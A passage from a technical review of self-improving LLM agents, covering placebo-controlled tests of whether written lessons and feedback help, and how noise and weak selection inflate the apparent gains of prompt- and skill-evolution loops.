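Shuffling the tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain into a loss, but Song and colleagues followed the order of the task numbers in every run on WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, so it is unknown whether Hippo would still show gains if the tasks were shuffled. In one of their examples, the agent learned from WebArena task 742 how to add members to a GitLab project. It then succeeded in every attempt at the next four tasks, which are similar to task 742 and which the agent without memory had always failed.

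## Do the written lessons matter? Tests with altered and placebo feedback

When an agent fails, writes a lesson and then succeeds, the lesson may not be the reason. The second try might have worked without it, or any extra text in the prompt might have helped. To test whether the lesson's content mattered, researchers have to change that content and keep everything else the same.

Take the spreadsheet agent that returned double the correct total for March. A full test would start from that failure and compare five conditions:

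| Condition | What the agent has besides the task |
|---|---|
| Real feedback | Its failed attempt and a note that the last row may already be a total |
| Placebo feedback | Its failed attempt and an equally long note with general advice to work carefully |
| Feedback from another task | Its failed attempt and a note about converting dates |
| No feedback | Its failed attempt |
| Fresh attempt | Nothing |

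Every condition needs the same number of attempts. The gap between real and placebo feedback then measures the effect of the content, and the gap between placebo feedback and fresh attempts measures the effect of the surrounding text. Together they make up the gap that matters to a developer with a fixed budget:

real − fresh = (real − placebo) + (placebo − fresh)

The two terms on the right can have opposite signs, so an agent can use its feedback and still do no better than it would by starting over.

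Feedback from another task is a useful second control, because it is as specific as the real feedback but doesn't apply to the task at hand. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a benchmark for simulated doctors, compares an agent given notes that match the patient's case with one given the same number of notes, from the same frozen memory, that don't match.

### Altering records and lessons

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered the memories of four agent systems, using 13 models and nine benchmarks. The paper distinguishes raw records, which are step-by-step logs of earlier successes, from condensed lessons, which a model writes after reading such logs. ExpeL collects both before testing begins, Dynamic Cheatsheet updates both between tasks, and G-Memory shares both among cooperating agents. ReasoningBank stores only lessons.

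The researchers deleted the records but left the heading above them, shuffled the steps within each record, or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They also deleted the lessons, garbled parts of them, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols. For a question about how a Russian grand duke's wife died, the real lessons were about checking names and refining searches, and one of the irrelevant statements was "Literature contains various genres and styles."

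Altering the records often lowered the score sharply, while altering the lessons usually made little difference. On some question-answering tasks, neither change had much effect. The table gives success rates in percent. The ALFWorld row shows one alteration of each kind, and the other rows show the range across all alterations.

| System, model and benchmark | Unaltered | Altered records | Altered lessons |
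|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, ALFWorld | 78.4 | 47.8 (irrelevant) | 77.6 (symbols) |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62 | 63–65 | 63–65 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 48 | 43–47 | 44–47 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60 | 55–60 | 56–60 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 37 | 41–42 | 34–44 |

On ALFWorld, the agent solved one fewer task out of 134 when symbols replaced the lessons, and 41 fewer with irrelevant records. Zhao and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 41 tasks. Chance could explain most of the differences in the other rows, which are based on 100 questions each.

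The 31-point drop is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the replaced records were examples that people had selected in advance. Deleting the records the agents had collected themselves lowered the score by only 6.8 points, or nine tasks. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own records lowered the score from 75.4% to 47.0%, but an agent that imitates steps in the wrong order may do worse than one with no records. Such a drop shows that the agent depends on its records, but to find out how much the records helped, researchers have to compare its scores with and without them.

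Zhao and colleagues made that comparison for ReasoningBank. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four WebArena sites they tested. Replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols made little difference and sometimes raised the score slightly. At face value, the agent benefited from having some text in that position, whatever its content. But even if memory had no effect, all four sites would show a drop by chance one time in 16. Ye and colleagues also found that repeated runs without memory could differ by more than four points on a single site.

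Larger models did not clearly use lessons better. Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones scored higher, but altering their lessons still had little effect, even though each model had written its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on HotpotQA with its real lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones.

### Why an altered lesson may leave the score unchanged

Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons. The first is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the task. In one WebArena task, the agent had to list the Anker chargers in a shop. With lessons, it typed the search term but didn't press Enter, saw no chargers on the page, and followed a lesson about how to respond when a search finds nothing. Without lessons, it pressed Enter and found the chargers.

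One of the lessons changed what this agent did, so the agent did not ignore its lessons. If lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, the overall score can stay level while the agent's behavior changes a great deal, as happened in Bai and colleagues' test of Reflexion on ALFWorld. Zhao and colleagues define faithful use of experience by changes in behavior, but they mainly measured success rates, which can miss such changes.

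The second reason is that models may give lessons little weight. The researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models by calculating how strongly the output responds to small changes in that part. Lessons had little influence in any layer, while the record of the current attempt dominated in the later layers. But the method averages over all the words in a part, so it could understate the influence of one decisive sentence in a long list.

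The third reason is that the model may not need the help. This probably explains the question-answering results, where the models already knew many of the facts.

The type of alteration matters too, because a model can recognize nonsense and skip it, while a false detail looks like any other fact. In the published example of a garbled lesson, error markers replace a few words but most of the advice is still readable, so an agent that followed the advice closely might score about the same with this version. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) compares two kinds of corruption in an agent that rewrites its text memory. Recall was 76% both after a clean rewrite and with random text at a rate of 40%, but it fell to 60% when the researchers altered details at the same rate.

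Other experiments show that a memory's content can have a large effect. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), the researchers paused an agent partway through a task, made copies of it and changed only its memory files. Erasing the files lowered success by 14.1 points on average, and replacing them with files from another task lowered it by 11.5. However, the researchers had trained this model's weights to use such files. The original files also came from the task in progress, so the result doesn't show that general lessons help on new tasks.

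A lesson can also influence an agent when it shouldn't. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes agents that chose a good tool and failed by chance. Some of the lessons written afterward contained advice to switch to the other tool after an error. In the next run, agents that read these lessons chose the other tool first, before any error had occurred. Swapped and irrelevant lessons served as controls, so the mere presence of a lesson does not explain the effect.

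### Code repair: feedback that only makes up for the failed program

Code repair suits a placebo experiment because programs either pass their tests or fail them. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested three small coding models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each of the 290 cases paired a model with a Python problem that it had failed in all eight earlier attempts. The model then made four new attempts under each of five conditions. A case counted as solved if at least one new program passed both the public tests and other tests that never appeared in the prompt.

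| In the prompt besides the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and general advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Results of failed tests | 15 |
| Failed program and results of failed tests | 26 |
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |

The test results listed up to six inputs the program had handled wrongly, with the expected outputs. The placebo had the same number of bullet points, and the two kinds of prompt were almost the same length on average.

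Comparing only the first and fourth rows, a researcher could report that test results more than tripled the number of solved cases. That would be true, but deleting the failed program worked equally well. These are the differences in percentage points:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Program and test results vs. program alone | +6.2 | 3.1 to 9.6 |
| Program and test results vs. program and placebo | +5.2 | 1.7 to 8.8 |
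| Fresh attempts vs. program alone | +6.2 | 2.5 to 10.0 |
| Program and test results vs. fresh attempts | 0.0 | −4.4 to 4.4 |

The second row is good evidence that the models used the content of the test results. But the models solved 15 fewer cases with placebo feedback than with fresh attempts, so the 15 cases gained from the content only made up for that loss. The last interval is wide enough that either method could have a modest advantage.

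In an extra condition, the models were told that they had failed but did not see the failed program. They solved 23 cases, close to the 26 solved by fresh attempts. Most of the harm therefore came from showing the failed program, either because of its content or because it made the prompt longer. This fits Verma's results for small coding models.

Test results and fresh attempts each solved 26 cases, but only six of these were the same. Together they solved 46, but with eight attempts per case instead of four, and eight fresh attempts might also have solved more than 26.

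Two other checks weaken the case that the content of the feedback matters. In a separate sample of 60 cases, attempts with placebo feedback solved two more than attempts with real test results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. İşcan also noticed that, among cases where the failed program already passed at least a third of the public tests, attempts with feedback had solved ten more than fresh attempts. In a follow-up on 69 such cases, attempts with feedback solved six more than fresh attempts (p = 0.07) but only one more than attempts with a placebo (p = 0.50).

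A later study, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), tested a more elaborate system in which a controller learned from errors what repair advice to put in the prompt. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and made four attempts at each of 40 hard cases. The learned advice had to beat the same controller without further learning by at least three cases, and then beat placebo feedback by at least five.

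| Feedback | Cases solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Real errors | 10 |
| Placebo | 12 |
| Errors from another task | 8 |
| Controller without further learning | 7 |

The system passed the first test and failed the second. Without a placebo, solving ten cases against seven would have looked like a modest success. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit, and these counts come only from the public tests.

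Larger models can also do better without feedback, at least by some measures. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which answers written from scratch scored higher than answers that drew on a user's comments. But a model assigned those scores, and the judge Don-Yehiya and colleagues used in their own work often failed to credit real repairs.

### Test generation: a placebo with the right totals

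In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models three rounds to write tests that expose faulty programs. In one condition, the models received real feedback in the second and third rounds, listing which faulty programs each earlier test input had exposed and which ones remained. In another, they received placebo feedback with the same layout, history and totals, but with the inputs paired with faulty programs at random. In a third, they wrote the same number of tests without feedback.

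The score was the share of faulty programs exposed, using only programs that had played no part in the feedback. A test counted only if several accepted programs agreed on its correct output. These are the differences on 138 held-out tasks, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo feedback vs. no feedback | −11.39 (−14.44 to −8.48) | +4.47 (2.28 to 6.74) |
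| Real vs. placebo feedback | +1.99 (0.08 to 3.88) | +0.28 (−1.41 to 2.03) |

Adding the two rows shows that real feedback, compared with none, led to a loss of 9.4 points for the first model and a gain of 4.8 for the second. The placebo alone produced most of both effects, which would otherwise have looked like feedback harming one model and helping the other. The first model often failed to follow the required format in the longer exchange, so it had fewer usable tests.

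Liang and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than two points would not matter in practice. Real feedback would count as better if the interval for the difference was entirely above 2 points, and as equivalent if the interval was entirely between −2 and 2. Neither model met either standard, so both results are inconclusive, although Qwen3.5 missed equivalence by only 0.03 points.

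The interval for Qwen2.5 does exclude zero, which hints at a small benefit. That benefit disappeared when the researchers kept equal numbers of usable tests from the two conditions, leaving a difference of −0.30 points (−0.90 to 0.30). This result doesn't rule out a benefit, because feedback could work partly by helping a model write more usable tests.

The held-out experiment also departed from its original plan. Too few tasks had the required 20 faulty programs, so the researchers lowered the requirement to 18. Because they did this before running the models, the change is unlikely to have favored either condition. In an earlier experiment on 114 other tasks, real and placebo feedback differed by +0.13 points (−1.56 to 1.80) and −0.50 points (−2.13 to 1.08), but the researchers designed that placebo after seeing the results with real feedback.

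*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for laboratory data. A language model repeatedly edited a predictive model and chose which measurements to collect next. The resulting model ranked the candidates no better than a model with random edits (difference −0.008 on a transformed correlation scale, interval −0.034 to 0.018). Repeated feedback also had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation.

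### A model that always hears "incorrect"

Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, gave models 20 rounds on each question. In every round, the model could see its earlier answers and the feedback on them. As a control, they replaced the feedback with a constant message, either that the answer was incorrect or that it was correct.

They report a surprising result on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Models that always received the message "incorrect" reached 80.3%, compared with 79.4% for models that used their own feedback. However, the first figure includes a majority vote over several of the model's answers, and the second does not. The averages for the two models tested, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, show the effect of the vote:

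| Feedback | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own comments | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Always "incorrect" | 76.0% | 80.3% |
| Always "correct" | 77.6% | 77.8% |

The constant "incorrect" message did about three points worse than the model's own feedback without voting, and better by less than one question with voting. Each score is also the best of 20 rounds, which increases the effect of chance. The results therefore don't show that false feedback is better than the model's own.

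The constant "incorrect" message was true whenever the model's answer was wrong, and in those cases it gave the model a reason to think again. But the message was the same for right and wrong answers, so the model couldn't use it to decide which ones to keep. Voting probably limited the harm by recovering right answers that the model had given in some rounds and abandoned in others. Without voting, the models scored 92.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 with their own feedback, 87.5% with constant "incorrect" and 81.7% with constant "correct".

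In another of the study's controls, which gives clearer evidence about feedback, some models saw their earlier answers for the same 20 rounds without any comments. Their average best score on GPQA-Diamond was 80.0%, against 81.0% for models that also commented on their own answers. Models that commented averaged higher on all six benchmarks, by as much as 9.8 points on one set of coding tasks. The number of rounds can't explain that gap, but commenting also gives a model more text and more computation. A placebo comment of the same length would show how much the content added.

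When the feedback showed whether each answer was right, the average score on GPQA-Diamond reached 99.5%. Each question has only four options, so a model can reach that score by ruling out the rejected answers.

### Imperfect placebos and lessons the agent already knows

A placebo can contain useful information by accident. Liang and colleagues' placebo still showed how many faulty programs the tests had exposed, so their comparison measures only the value of showing which input exposed which program. İşcan's general advice might have pointed a model to a requirement it had missed. In both cases, the gap between real and placebo feedback would understate what feedback contributes. A placebo that distracts the model lowers its score, which makes real feedback look better than it is. A condition with no added text helps reveal either problem.

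Some irrelevant text does seem harmless. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tests whether memories about a user change which news sources agents cite. Its placebo, a memory about a houseplant, had no detectable effect on any of five outcomes across six models. One model, Fable, cited right-leaning outlets 20 points more often with the placebo (p = 0.02), but with six models and five outcomes, chance alone should produce one or two p-values below 0.05.

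The small size of the models also limits the conclusions. İşcan's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Liang and colleagues' had 7 and 9 billion. Cheng and colleagues used more capable models and found that reflection clearly beat fresh attempts when the feedback described the defect, although that comparison had no placebo. The finding that feedback from test results worked only as well as starting over may therefore not apply to current coding agents.

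An agent that seems to ignore a lesson may already know it. A current model might check a spreadsheet for a total row without a reminder, in which case a developer could delete the note without affecting the score. A note that the model overlooks also adds nothing to the score, but if the lesson is useful, it needs clearer wording or a better place in the prompt.

One way to tell these cases apart is to store information the model could not otherwise have. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), the researchers hid a unique code in a long memory. The model found the code in all 22 trials and never produced it in 17 trials where it was absent. On tasks whose answers were in the memory, accuracy rose from 11.5% without the memory to 46.0% with it. Without the memory, the model sometimes got the answer from other text in the prompt or its own knowledge. These tests show that a model can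 find a stored fact, which is easier than recognizing when a general lesson applies.

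## Evolved prompts and skills: when chance decides which version is kept

A loop that searches for a better prompt or skill can write several versions, test them and keep the best one, so not every version has to be good. This works as long as the scores are accurate enough to separate better versions from worse ones. Zeng and colleagues examined whether they are in 1,030 complete evolution runs, covering seven published methods, six models and four benchmarks.

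Four of the methods revise text. GEPA rewrites a prompt, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill write skill documents, and ReasoningBank collects memories. The other three edit the agent's harness. The benchmarks were ALFWorld; SpreadsheetBench, which tests spreadsheet editing; OfficeQA, which asks questions about US Treasury documents; and Terminal-Bench, where the agent does long technical jobs through the command line. The researchers repeated the whole run eight or 16 times for each combination of method, model and benchmark they tested. They then scored every final artifact eight or 16 times on held-out tasks.

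### Two sources of variation

Suppose a developer runs GEPA once and scores the resulting prompt twice on the same tasks, getting 57% and then 53%. The scores differ because the model's output varies between attempts. The standard deviation of such repeated scores is the evaluation noise, σ (sigma).

If the developer reruns GEPA from scratch, it will produce a different prompt, which may be better or worse than the first in true quality. A prompt's true quality is the average score it would reach over endless repetitions. The run-to-run variation, τ (tau), is the standard deviation of true quality across runs.

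A score from one run, measured once, contains both kinds of variation. Their variances add, so the standard deviation s of such a score follows from

s² = σ² + τ²

Zeng and colleagues estimated σ from repeated scores of the same artifact. They estimated τ by comparing the average scores of artifacts from different runs and subtracting the noise that remained in those averages. Evaluation noise (σ) was between 1.0 and 3.7 percentage points on three of the benchmarks and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. Run-to-run variation (τ) ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. The typical value of s was between 1.7 and 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

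Meta-Harness, one of the harness methods, had the highest τ, 12.3 points, with GPT-5.4 nano on OfficeQA. Its runs averaged 22.6%, compared with 18.8% for the starting harness. With a τ that large, a single run could easily have made the method look highly effective or ineffective.

A developer who wants to know whether one finished prompt beats the old one has to account only for σ, and can reduce it by scoring both prompts more often. A researcher who claims that GEPA beats SkillOpt-Lite must also account for τ, because scoring one GEPA prompt a hundred times gives a precise figure for that prompt but not for the one the next run will produce.

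### How many runs a comparison needs

The average of N runs has a variance of s²/N, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2s²/N. The standard error of the difference is therefore s√(2/N). By the usual 5% standard, an observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If a true difference Δ is to pass that threshold 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for N gives

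N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² + τ²) / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × s² / Δ²

In the 171 published results that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, s is typically about 4.1 points, so N is 15.7 × 4.1² / 3.4², or about 23 runs per method. The middle half of these leads fell between 1.2 and 6.6 points, and the table shows the runs needed at each value.

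| Benchmark | 1.2-point difference | 3.4-point difference | 6.6-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Scoring each artifact M times replaces σ² in the formula with σ²/M. With many scorings per artifact, detecting a 3.4-point difference on Terminal-Bench would take about three runs instead of 23, because most of the variation there is evaluation noise. On ALFWorld the number would fall only from 19 to nine, because the evolution runs themselves differ more. Adding either runs or scorings takes substantial compute. One evolution run on Terminal-Bench uses about 43 million tokens, and one scoring of the result takes 53 long attempts.

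Zeng and colleagues also simulated a results table with one run per method. On Terminal-Bench, the best of the four text methods ranked first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. On the other benchmarks, the figure was between 51% and 73%. A wrong ranking doesn't always make much difference, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench, GEPA averaged 73.5%, Trace2Skill 72.7% and ReasoningBank 71.9%, while the agent without any of them averaged 72.4%.

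Some gains were far larger than the noise, but the researchers traced most of the largest ones to flaws in the tests.

### Good candidates and nearly random choices

An evolution loop can stall because the proposer writes nothing useful or because the selector fails to pick out what is useful. Zeng and colleagues tested the two parts separately and argue that the selector is the bottleneck.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acting as the proposer, read records of ten Terminal-Bench tasks and wrote 100 skills. The agent then attempted each of ten other tasks 16 times with each skill, for a total of 16,000 attempts. The researchers estimated how often the agent would succeed if it could use the best of K randomly drawn skills for each task. The estimate rose from 49.2% with one skill to 61.8% with all 100.

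Most of that rise would be expected even if all the skills were equally good. The curve expected in that case, called the equal-quality null, reaches about 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are the evidence of real differences, but that figure depends on an assumption in the statistical model about how similar the skills can be. Other settings gave an excess of 2.2 to 6.4 points, and at the low end the result overlapped with what equal skills would produce.

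The researchers also point to a single skill that reached 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill, but chance could account for most of that lead. If all 160 attempts with a skill had the same 49% chance of success, the standard deviation of its score would be about 4 points, and the best of 100 identical skills would score about 10 points above the average. The tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the expected lead smaller.

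To test the selector, the researchers used a second pool of 100 skills and 11 tasks. The selector compared two skills using the result of one attempt with each on a task, and the researchers used the remaining attempts to measure each skill's quality. The selector picked the better skill 49.7% of the time. The selection rules of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which used two attempts per skill, were right 48.6% of the time. The researchers also tried three versions of a judge, using the same DeepSeek model that did the tasks. The judge read the full record of an attempt without being told the outcome, and was right between 45.4% and 49.0% of the time. A stronger judge might do better.

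One attempt with each skill is weak evidence of which is better. Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time with skill A and 50% of the time with skill B. If it tries each skill once, A succeeds and B fails with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The reverse happens 20% of the time. In the other half of cases, the results are the same and the selector picks at random. It therefore picks A only 55% of the time, despite a true difference of ten percentage points.

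Real loops usually have more evidence, because they add up results from a set of validation tasks. With 18 tasks, the number Zeng and colleagues used for full runs on Terminal-Bench, a selector would recognize the same true advantage of ten points about 73% of the time, and one of five points about 62% of the time. The 49.7% therefore describes a harder choice than a complete loop makes, but the loop's choices are still unreliable when improvements are small, as they typically are.

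Some of the skills in this pool look useful to a human reader. One of the two with the highest average gain contains advice to copy function and class names exactly as the task gives them, because hidden tests call the code by those names.

### Gains that disappeared when the same artifacts were scored again

Zeng and colleagues rescored the versions from 32 completed runs on Terminal-Bench, eight for each combination of SkillOpt-Lite or GEPA with one of two models. During evolution, each version had made one attempt at each of the 18 validation tasks, and scores from these attempts had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers gave every version eight new attempts per task, the change in score over the same runs was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

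Both sets of scores came from the same 18 tasks. If the prompts and skills had overfit to those tasks, re-scoring would also have shown a gain. It showed none, so the original gain came from luck in individual attempts.

A hypothetical example shows how a loop can produce a rising curve by chance. The starting version has a true success rate of 50% and solves nine of the 18 tasks.

| Version | True success rate | Tasks solved | Kept? | Score on record |
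|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 9 | – | 50% |
| Candidate 1 | 50% | 11 | Yes | 61% |
| Candidate 2 | 55% | 10 | No | 61% |
| Candidate 3 | 45% | 12 | Yes | 67% |

The recorded score rose by 17 points, but the agent's true success rate fell by 5. Candidate 1 was no better than the starting version and won by luck. The loop then stored its lucky score as the standard for later candidates. Candidate 2 was a real improvement, but with a true rate of 55%, it had only a 23% chance of beating that score by solving more than 11 of the 18 tasks.

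The loop stores each score, so its record is a best-so-far curve, which can't fall. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) prove this for their prompt optimizer and say that it follows from the definitions. They report a separate test score because the final validation score is too high on average.

The alternative is to score the current version again in every round, but a good version may then lose its place through bad luck. For a search that keeps four prompts and writes three rewrites of each, Acharya and colleagues calculate that 145 fresh examples per round would be enough to keep the chance of losing more than 20 points in a round at or below 5%. The bound is cautious, so fewer examples may be enough, but most of their own rounds used smaller batches.

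Luck also makes separate runs diverge. All the runs that Zeng and colleagues re-scored began with the same artifact, so τ was zero at the start. By the last round, τ had grown to between 2 and 5 points.

If poor selection is the bottleneck, better selection should produce better agents. Zeng and colleagues tested this by running SkillOpt-Lite for up to eight rounds with 16 attempts per validation task instead of one. The average test score of the final skills rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored as high as 80%, and the search stalled within four rounds because no later candidate could beat that score. The result supports the hypothesis, although the researchers give no interval for the three-point difference and validation required 16 times as many attempts.

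Hu and Tang instead varied the number of validation tasks. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. With 16 validation tasks, the final validation score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. More validation tasks also led to larger real gains on question classification, but not on mathematics.

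Their results complicate the claim that proposers are good enough. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, and using stronger models as proposers changed this little. But in Zeng and colleagues' selection pool, only about 30% of the skills were worse than having no skill. All the skills in that pool were first attempts at improving an unevolved agent, where improvements are easier to find. A better selector can't keep improving an agent if the proposer no longer produces useful changes.

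Hu and Tang also tested a low-compute correction for the reported gain. The developer sets aside 64 tasks that the loop never uses for selection and scores the starting and current instructions on them. This removes the bias on average, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

### PACE: demanding more evidence before accepting a change

Under greedy selection, a version that solved 21 of 40 tasks replaces one that solved 20. PACE, the acceptance test that ZayxShawn proposes, requires stronger evidence. The agent attempts the same tasks with the current version and with the candidate. The test counts only the tasks that one version solves and the other fails, each as a win or a loss for the candidate.

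The test treats these results as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

PACE accepts a candidate after eight straight wins, because seven raise its stake only to 17.1 (1.5⁷) and eight raise it to 25.6 (1.5⁸). If the candidate loses once along the way, it needs ten wins, because nine wins and a loss give only 19.2 (half of 1.5⁹). A candidate with eight wins and four losses has solved four more tasks than the current version, so greedy selection would accept it. Its stake is only 1.6, however, so PACE rejects it unless the eight wins all came first.

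If the candidate is no better than the current version, a win is no more likely than a loss. The average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The loop can therefore check the stake after every task and stop early without raising the risk of a false acceptance above 5%.

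ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy selection on small Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large and known improvement. In the other, no large improvement was available and the models' outputs varied randomly. After each accepted change, a check on 120 separate problems showed whether accuracy had really risen. These are the results on school mathematics, with accuracy changes in percentage points:

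| Experiment and model | Changes accepted per run, greedy | Greedy changes without a real gain | Changes accepted per run, PACE | Accuracy change, greedy | Accuracy change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known improvement, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 | +57 |
| Known improvement, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 | +74 |
| No large improvement, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |
| No large improvement, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 | −1 |
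| No large improvement, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

PACE clearly accepted fewer useless changes, but the evidence that it produces better agents is weaker. In the first experiment, the 1.5B model gained the same amount under both rules. The 20-point advantage with the 3B model comes from five runs, and it could be chance because the greedy results varied so much. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks also did as well as PACE there. The main advantage of betting is that the loop can stop early, which saved about 18% of the evaluations.

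A cautious selection rule can miss some of the available gain when improvements are small. ZayxShawn repeated the first experiment with a milder harmful instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points. Greedy selection gained all 18, while PACE gained 14. Improvements of three or four points, which are common in published comparisons, would usually fail the test with only 40 tasks.

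The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. A run that tests 20 useless candidates may accept one on average, and the chance of accepting at least one can be as high as 64%. Hu and Tang add that the limit no longer holds if the loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same tasks, or reuses the tasks in later rounds.

Hu and Tang compared greedy selection with several stricter rules, including PACE, and none of the stricter rules reliably produced larger held-out gains over a complete run. The loss of accuracy that ZayxShawn saw under greedy selection appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the larger study they had registered in advance. One possible reason is that greedy selection becomes stricter by accident. Once it keeps a version that scored well by luck, that inflated score raises the threshold for later candidates and blocks bad ones along with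 good ones.

### Selecting on separate tasks

A loop can also go wrong by choosing versions on the same tasks it used to write them. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) guards against this with a second set of tasks. In each round, the agent attempts the first set, and a model uses the records to rewrite the agent's strategy, skills and procedures. The system adopts the rewrite as its best version only if it scores strictly higher than the previous best on the second set. If no rewrite passes, the agent keeps its original prompt. Because the second set helps determine which version is kept, the researchers report results on a third.

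To measure how much this check helps, Nguyen and colleagues removed it and selected versions on the same tasks used to develop them. On ALFWorld, the chosen version scored 100% on those tasks but only 66.7% on the test tasks.

That drop does not mean the agent lost ability. The version chosen with the check solved 67.3% of the test tasks, and the agent with no evolved text solved 63.6%. Removing the check lowered the score by 0.6 points, less than one task in 134, so the agent still did slightly better than it had at the start. The check mainly corrected the reported score, which would otherwise have been 100% for an agent that solves two-thirds of its tasks.

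The check probably matters more when the rewrites are harmful. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, every rewrite lowered the validation score, so the system kept the original prompt and scored 0.437, about the same as the basic agent's 0.429. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes without such a check, scored 0.136. The two systems also write and use their notes differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the check's effect. On ALFWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 70.7%, slightly more than the checked system's 69.3% in the main comparison.

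### A gain that survived

Selecting prompts on a small validation set can exaggerate a real improvement. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. GPT-5.4 did the research, and GPT-5.5 read the records and rewrote the agent's two system prompts. The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0 if the answer was wrong and otherwise depended on the citations, for example on whether the cited page supported the claim.

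The researchers used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for the final test, with no topic in more than one set. GEPA produced six new versions. The best one raised the validation reward from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, the reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The validation score overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6.

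Lumer and colleagues then repeated the whole search twice.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.202 | +0.079 |
| Second | +0.290 | +0.130 |
| Third | +0.147 | +0.112 |

All three test gains are clearly above zero and average 0.107. The validation gains predicted their size poorly, since the third run had the smallest validation gain but not the smallest test gain.

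The researchers conclude that the gap came from choosing the best of several versions based on few tasks and a noisy judge. Memorization seems less likely, although nearly half of the winning prompts' text was a list of training questions with answers and sources. The list could hardly have raised the validation score, because the validation questions covered other topics. It didn't seem to help on the training questions either, where the new prompts gained 0.090, about as much as on the test.

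The useful part of the prompts was general advice to state the answer first, attach one citation to each claim and check that the page supports it. On 100 test tasks, prompts with this advice but without the memorized answers gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompts. The difference could be due to chance. A developer who already knew this advice could therefore have achieved much of the improvement by writing it into the prompts by hand.

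Because language models assign most of the reward, the gain could also reflect the judges' biases. The agent, the prompt writer and the judges all came from OpenAI. As a check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 re-score 12 test tasks. The gain was 0.129 by its scores, compared with 0.069 by the original judges' scores on the same tasks. A human reviewer agreed with the original judge on 80% of 45 decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Both samples are small, but neither suggests that the improvement exists only in the original judges' scores.

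The form of the feedback seems to have mattered more than the precision of the score. Normally, GPT-5.5 received comments on which aspect of the citations was weak and why. When the researchers replaced those comments with a single number, the average change on 120 test tasks went from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021. Scoring every attempt three times and averaging the results did not increase the gain. Each of these conditions had only two runs. With the single number, one run found no improvement, and the other raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

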